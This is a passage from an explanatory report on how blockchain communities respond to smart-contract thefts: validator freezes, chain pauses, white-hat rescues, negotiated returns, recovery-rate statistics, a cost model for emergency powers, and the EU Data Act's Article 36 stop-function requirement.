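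The system blocks only what its rules forbid, and Elem and Talmon describe it as having no false alarms by construction. But a badly written rule would still block honest users, and an attack that no rule covers would go through. The developers face the same specification problem as in formal verification. The system also relies on the network's operator to enforce the rules and not to drop transactions for other reasons.

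### Interventions by whole blockchains

Validators are the operators who check transactions and add them to a blockchain's ledger. If enough of them agree, they can ignore a thief's transactions, stop the blockchain or install software that moves the stolen money. White's *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* describes two recent pauses. The table adds older cases from Elem and Talmon.

| Theft | Amount taken | Who acted and how | Outcome |
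|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, June 2016 | 3.6 million ether | Ethereum's developers, operators and users adopted new software in July | All of it returned |
| Cetus, on Sui, May 2025 | $220 million | Validators froze two addresses, then a vote approved a transfer | $162 million recovered |
| Balancer, on Gnosis Chain, November 2025 | At least $9.4 million | A bridge board stopped outflows, then the community approved new software | $9.4 million recovered about a month later |
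| ApeChain, December 2026 | 268 million counterfeit tokens | The team paused the blockchain and froze the tokens still on it | 138 million had already left, worth $9.87 million |
| Hydration, December 2026 | $2.23 million | Hydration paused its network | No recovery reported by December 3 |

The 2016 reversal was possible because the DAO's rules kept the stolen ether in a new fund that could not pay out for several weeks, which gave the community time to debate. New software then moved the ether to a contract from which investors could withdraw it. Opponents kept running the old software, and their blockchain, where the theft was never reversed, survives as Ethereum Classic.

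After the theft from Cetus, an exchange, validators on Sui refused to process transactions from the thief's two addresses, which held $162 million. Cetus then asked for a vote on changing the software to recover the money. The Sui Foundation abstained, and the votes in favor represented 90.9 percent of the staked coins. The money went to a wallet that requires four of six signatures, with keys held by Cetus, the foundation and the security firm OtterSec.

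A blockchain's operators can freeze only what is still on it. Validators could not freeze about $58 million of the money stolen from Cetus because it had already left the chain. At Hydration, where the attacker forged a price and borrowed against it, about $1.9 million of the $2.23 million stolen went to Ethereum, assuming a dollar-backed token among the stolen assets kept its value.

Several other groups recovered money after the Balancer theft. StakeWise issues tokens that represent staked coins. An emergency group of seven parties, only one of them StakeWise's core team, destroyed the tokens in the thief's wallet and issued replacements, recovering $20.7 million. This and the recovery at Gnosis total about $30 million, roughly a quarter of the amount stolen. On Sonic, another blockchain, developers froze the suspected thief's accounts within two hours, but the freeze did not cover every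 way of authorizing a payment, and the thief got away with 78.5 percent of the money there.

The power to freeze funds is more common than the idea of an unchangeable ledger suggests. Elem and Talmon report that the exchange Bybit examined 166 blockchains and found 16 with active functions for freezing funds and 19 more that could add them with minor changes. Some of the projects dispute Bybit's classification. VeChain, for example, says its validators can block only addresses that its community has voted to block.

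### Rescues and negotiated returns

Friendly hackers sometimes use a flaw to move money to safety before a thief can take it, as they did during the 2023 attacks on Curve. Others help developers respond to an attack. When thieves attacked Cork Protocol in May 2025, its developers called in SEAL911, a volunteer emergency line. The developers paused the remaining markets within about an hour, but the first market had already lost its money.

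Users have to trust a rescuer to return their money, and the rescuer risks prosecution because the rescue looks like theft. SEAL911 works under an agreement that gives rescuers some legal protection if they act in good faith.

Negotiation has produced some of the largest recoveries. The thief who took $611 million from Poly Network in 2021 returned it, and Euler got money back from the thief who took $197 million in 2023. ApeChain and Hydration have each offered its attacker 10 percent of the stolen funds to return the rest.

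Such offers can recover money, but they also reward theft. Hydration's offer is worth about $223,000, more than ten times Immunefi's median payout for a critical bug. Someone who finds a serious flaw could conclude that stealing first and negotiating afterward pays better than reporting it.

### How much stolen money comes back

Published recovery rates for 2025 range from about 7 to 13 percent. The sources count different thefts, and some treat frozen money as recovered. BeInCrypto, a news site, reports Global Ledger's figures as 6.52 percent returned and 9.52 percent frozen. TodayOnChain summarizes the security company PeckShield's count, which includes scams as well as hacks. Digital Money Box's *Crypto Hacks Swipe Nearly $3 Billion In 2025 Despite Fewer Attacks* reports figures from another security company, SlowMist.

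| Count for 2025 | Total taken | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Ledger | $4.04 billion | About $263 million returned | 6.5% |
| PeckShield, including $1.37 billion in scams | $4.04 billion | $334.9 million | 8.3% |
| SlowMist | Nearly $3 billion | $387 million returned or frozen | About 13% |

The $387 million that SlowMist reports as recovered or frozen came from 18 incidents with total losses of $1.95 billion, a recovery rate of 20 percent. That rate could easily mislead because it leaves out every incident in which nothing was recovered or frozen.

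Recovery may have improved in 2026. Global Ledger's *NEW REPORT* compares the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Victims recovered money in 5 of 119 incidents in 2025 and 16 of 224 in 2026. The share of lost value recovered rose from 4.6 to 10.86 percent. The rise in the share of incidents with a recovery, from 4.2 to 7.1 percent, is small enough that it could be due to chance, and the huge Bybit theft lowered the share of value recovered in 2025.

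None of these rates covers only contract flaws, because the totals also include losses from stolen keys. One theft can also change a whole year's rate, and the rate for 2026 will depend largely on how much of the frozen money Binance gets back.

### The case for and against emergency powers

The strongest reason to keep an emergency power is that a few thefts cause most of the damage. Elem and Talmon attribute about 80 percent of the losses in their 601 cases to fewer than 50 incidents. A power that a team uses once in ten years can therefore be worth having. They compare designs with this formula:

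expected cost = standing cost + Σ probability of attack × (response time × rate of loss + disruption)

The sum covers each type of attack. The standing cost is the harm the power does even when nobody uses it, mainly by reducing trust in the contract. Elem and Talmon acknowledge that teams cannot estimate some of these quantities with much confidence.

To show how the terms interact, suppose a contract holds $100 million and has a 5 percent chance each year of an attack that takes $1 million a minute. Ignoring disruption, the only standing cost is the risk that a thief steals the emergency keys and uses them to take everything.

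| Who can act | Response time | Expected yearly loss from attacks | Yearly chance of key theft | Expected yearly loss from key theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few keyholders | 30 minutes | $1.5 million | 4% | $4 million | $5.5 million |
| A council | 75 minutes | $3.75 million | 0.5% | $0.5 million | $4.25 million |
| A community vote | Several days | $5 million | 0% | None | $5 million |

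With these numbers the council does best, which matches Elem and Talmon's preference for delegated bodies. But if the keys can only pause the contract, a thief who steals them cannot take the money, and the small group becomes the cheapest option at $1.5 million. If an attack takes everything in one transaction, all three options lose $5 million to attacks and the keys only add risk. The powers a key grants may therefore matter more than who holds it. Ahmadvand and colleagues similarly advise bridge operators to separate the keys that move assets from the keys that stop the bridge.

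Powerful keys are a security risk. Ten of the 72 bridge attacks involved a stolen or misused administrator's key, with losses of $176 million. White reports that in November 2026 an attacker drained $5.71 million from the protocol Pots Money after one of its governance accounts created a billion new tokens.

People with a legitimate power to freeze tokens can also use it for purposes that others reject. Tether, which issues a dollar-backed token, froze $182 million linked to Venezuela's state oil company in January 2026. The issuer of WLFI, another token, blocked $107 million belonging to the investor Justin Sun. Neither was responding to a flaw in a contract. Users who accept a freeze function as protection against thieves also have to trust its holder's judgment about whom else to freeze.

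Emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency, a problem Elem and Talmon also note in governments. After its recovery, StakeWise instead began a vote to give up the power it had just used. Giving it up would restore the promise that nobody can alter users' balances, but the next theft may then be impossible to reverse.

Elem and Talmon also scored the tone of 271 online posts about interventions. The average was +0.028 on a scale from −1 to +1, and they interpret this as a sign that communities tend to accept the power to intervene. A score so close to zero is better evidence of divided opinion than of acceptance.

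### What EU law requires

The EU's Data Act, which governs access to data and cloud services, requires some smart contracts to have a stop function. Article 36 calls for a mechanism "to terminate the continued execution of transactions" and for internal functions that can reset, stop or interrupt the contract. It also requires access controls, a high degree of robustness and a way to archive records. The vendor must assess whether the contract complies and issue a formal declaration.

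Article 36 covers only contracts that carry out agreements to make data available, such as one that releases a machine's sensor readings to a customer who has paid. It does not require a lending market or exchange to have a pause function. The duties fall on vendors and on people who deploy such contracts for others as a business. An explanatory passage in the law, reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, exempts contracts that a company develops only for its own use. It also says that stopping a contract implies the consent of both parties to the agreement, which is different from letting an administrator act alone.

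The European Commission has proposed deleting Article 36 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. It argues that terms such as "robustness" lack clear definitions and that a stop function may be incompatible with public blockchains. Frankfurt School (2026), a German business school, supports the deletion and calls the provision unworkable. The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026) opposes the deletion, arguing that data-sharing contracts should remain secure and controllable.

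The Commission's complaint about vague terms is reasonable, but its technical objection is weaker. A contract on an unchangeable ledger can still have a pause function, as Balancer's newer pools did. Deciding who should control the pause is harder, and Article 36 leaves that largely open.

Article 36 stays in force unless the European Parliament and the Council of the EU agree to delete it. The Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, kept the proposed deletion, and the member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The part of the Omnibus that took effect in July concerns the AI Act, not smart contracts.
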